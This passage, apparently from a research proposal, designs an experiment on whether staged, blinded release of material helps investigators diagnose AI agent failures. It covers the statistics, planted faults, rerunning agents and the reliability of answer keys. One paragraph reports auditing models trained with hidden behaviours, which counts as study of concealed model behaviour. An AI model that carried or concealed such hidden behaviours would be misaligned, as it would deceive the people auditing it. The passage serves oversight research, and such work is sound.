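The researchers would randomly assign teams to be blinded or unblinded. Unblinded teams would receive all the material at once, including a theory from the supposed developer. Blinded teams would receive the same material in the proposed order. The theory would be right in half the cases, because a correct theory helps an investigator and a wrong one misleads her.

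Suppose that a right theory raises a team's accuracy by g percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by w, and that developers are right in a share q of incidents. Seeing the theory early then helps on average only if

qg > (1 − q)w

If a right theory adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 30, developers would have to be right more than 75% of the time for their theories to help on average. These numbers are invented, and the experiment would measure the actual values, g and w. Blinded teams also see the theory eventually, so the researchers should compare accuracy after every release. If blinded teams do well until the sixth release and then adopt wrong theories as readily as the others, a staged release alone is not enough.

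The test would need about 170 judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level. That is 34 teams in total if each judges ten transcripts. In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same team or about the same transcript are not independent.

Planted faults can also be too easy to find. Xu and Gao found 95 to 100% of the planted errors in two sets of agent runs with a simple classifier that read each reasoning step in isolation. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. The researchers should run such a classifier first and discard any transcript in which it finds the planted error. They should also include natural failures whose cause they have confirmed by rerunning the agent.

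The way a behaviour is planted also affects how hard it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the model and in 58% with the best additional tool. Models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to investigate than models that learned it from demonstrations. A test that used only one kind of model could therefore make investigators look better or worse than they are.

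The answer key needs as much care as the transcripts. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators knew how each run had ended and saw suggestions from three AI models before choosing the decisive step, so their labels may share those models' mistakes. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer version of Who&When have more than one acceptable answer. In the proposed experiment, the researchers would know which cause they had planted, but the model might have failed for another reason. They should remove the planted cause, rerun the agent many times, and keep the transcript only if the failure becomes much rarer.

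People without a stake in the standard should grade the answers and publish the scoring method in advance. If blinded teams are no more accurate, investigators should drop the staged release to save time. Most of the other rules would still apply, because an outside lead, preserved evidence and a published list of redactions do not depend on the order in which anyone reads a transcript.
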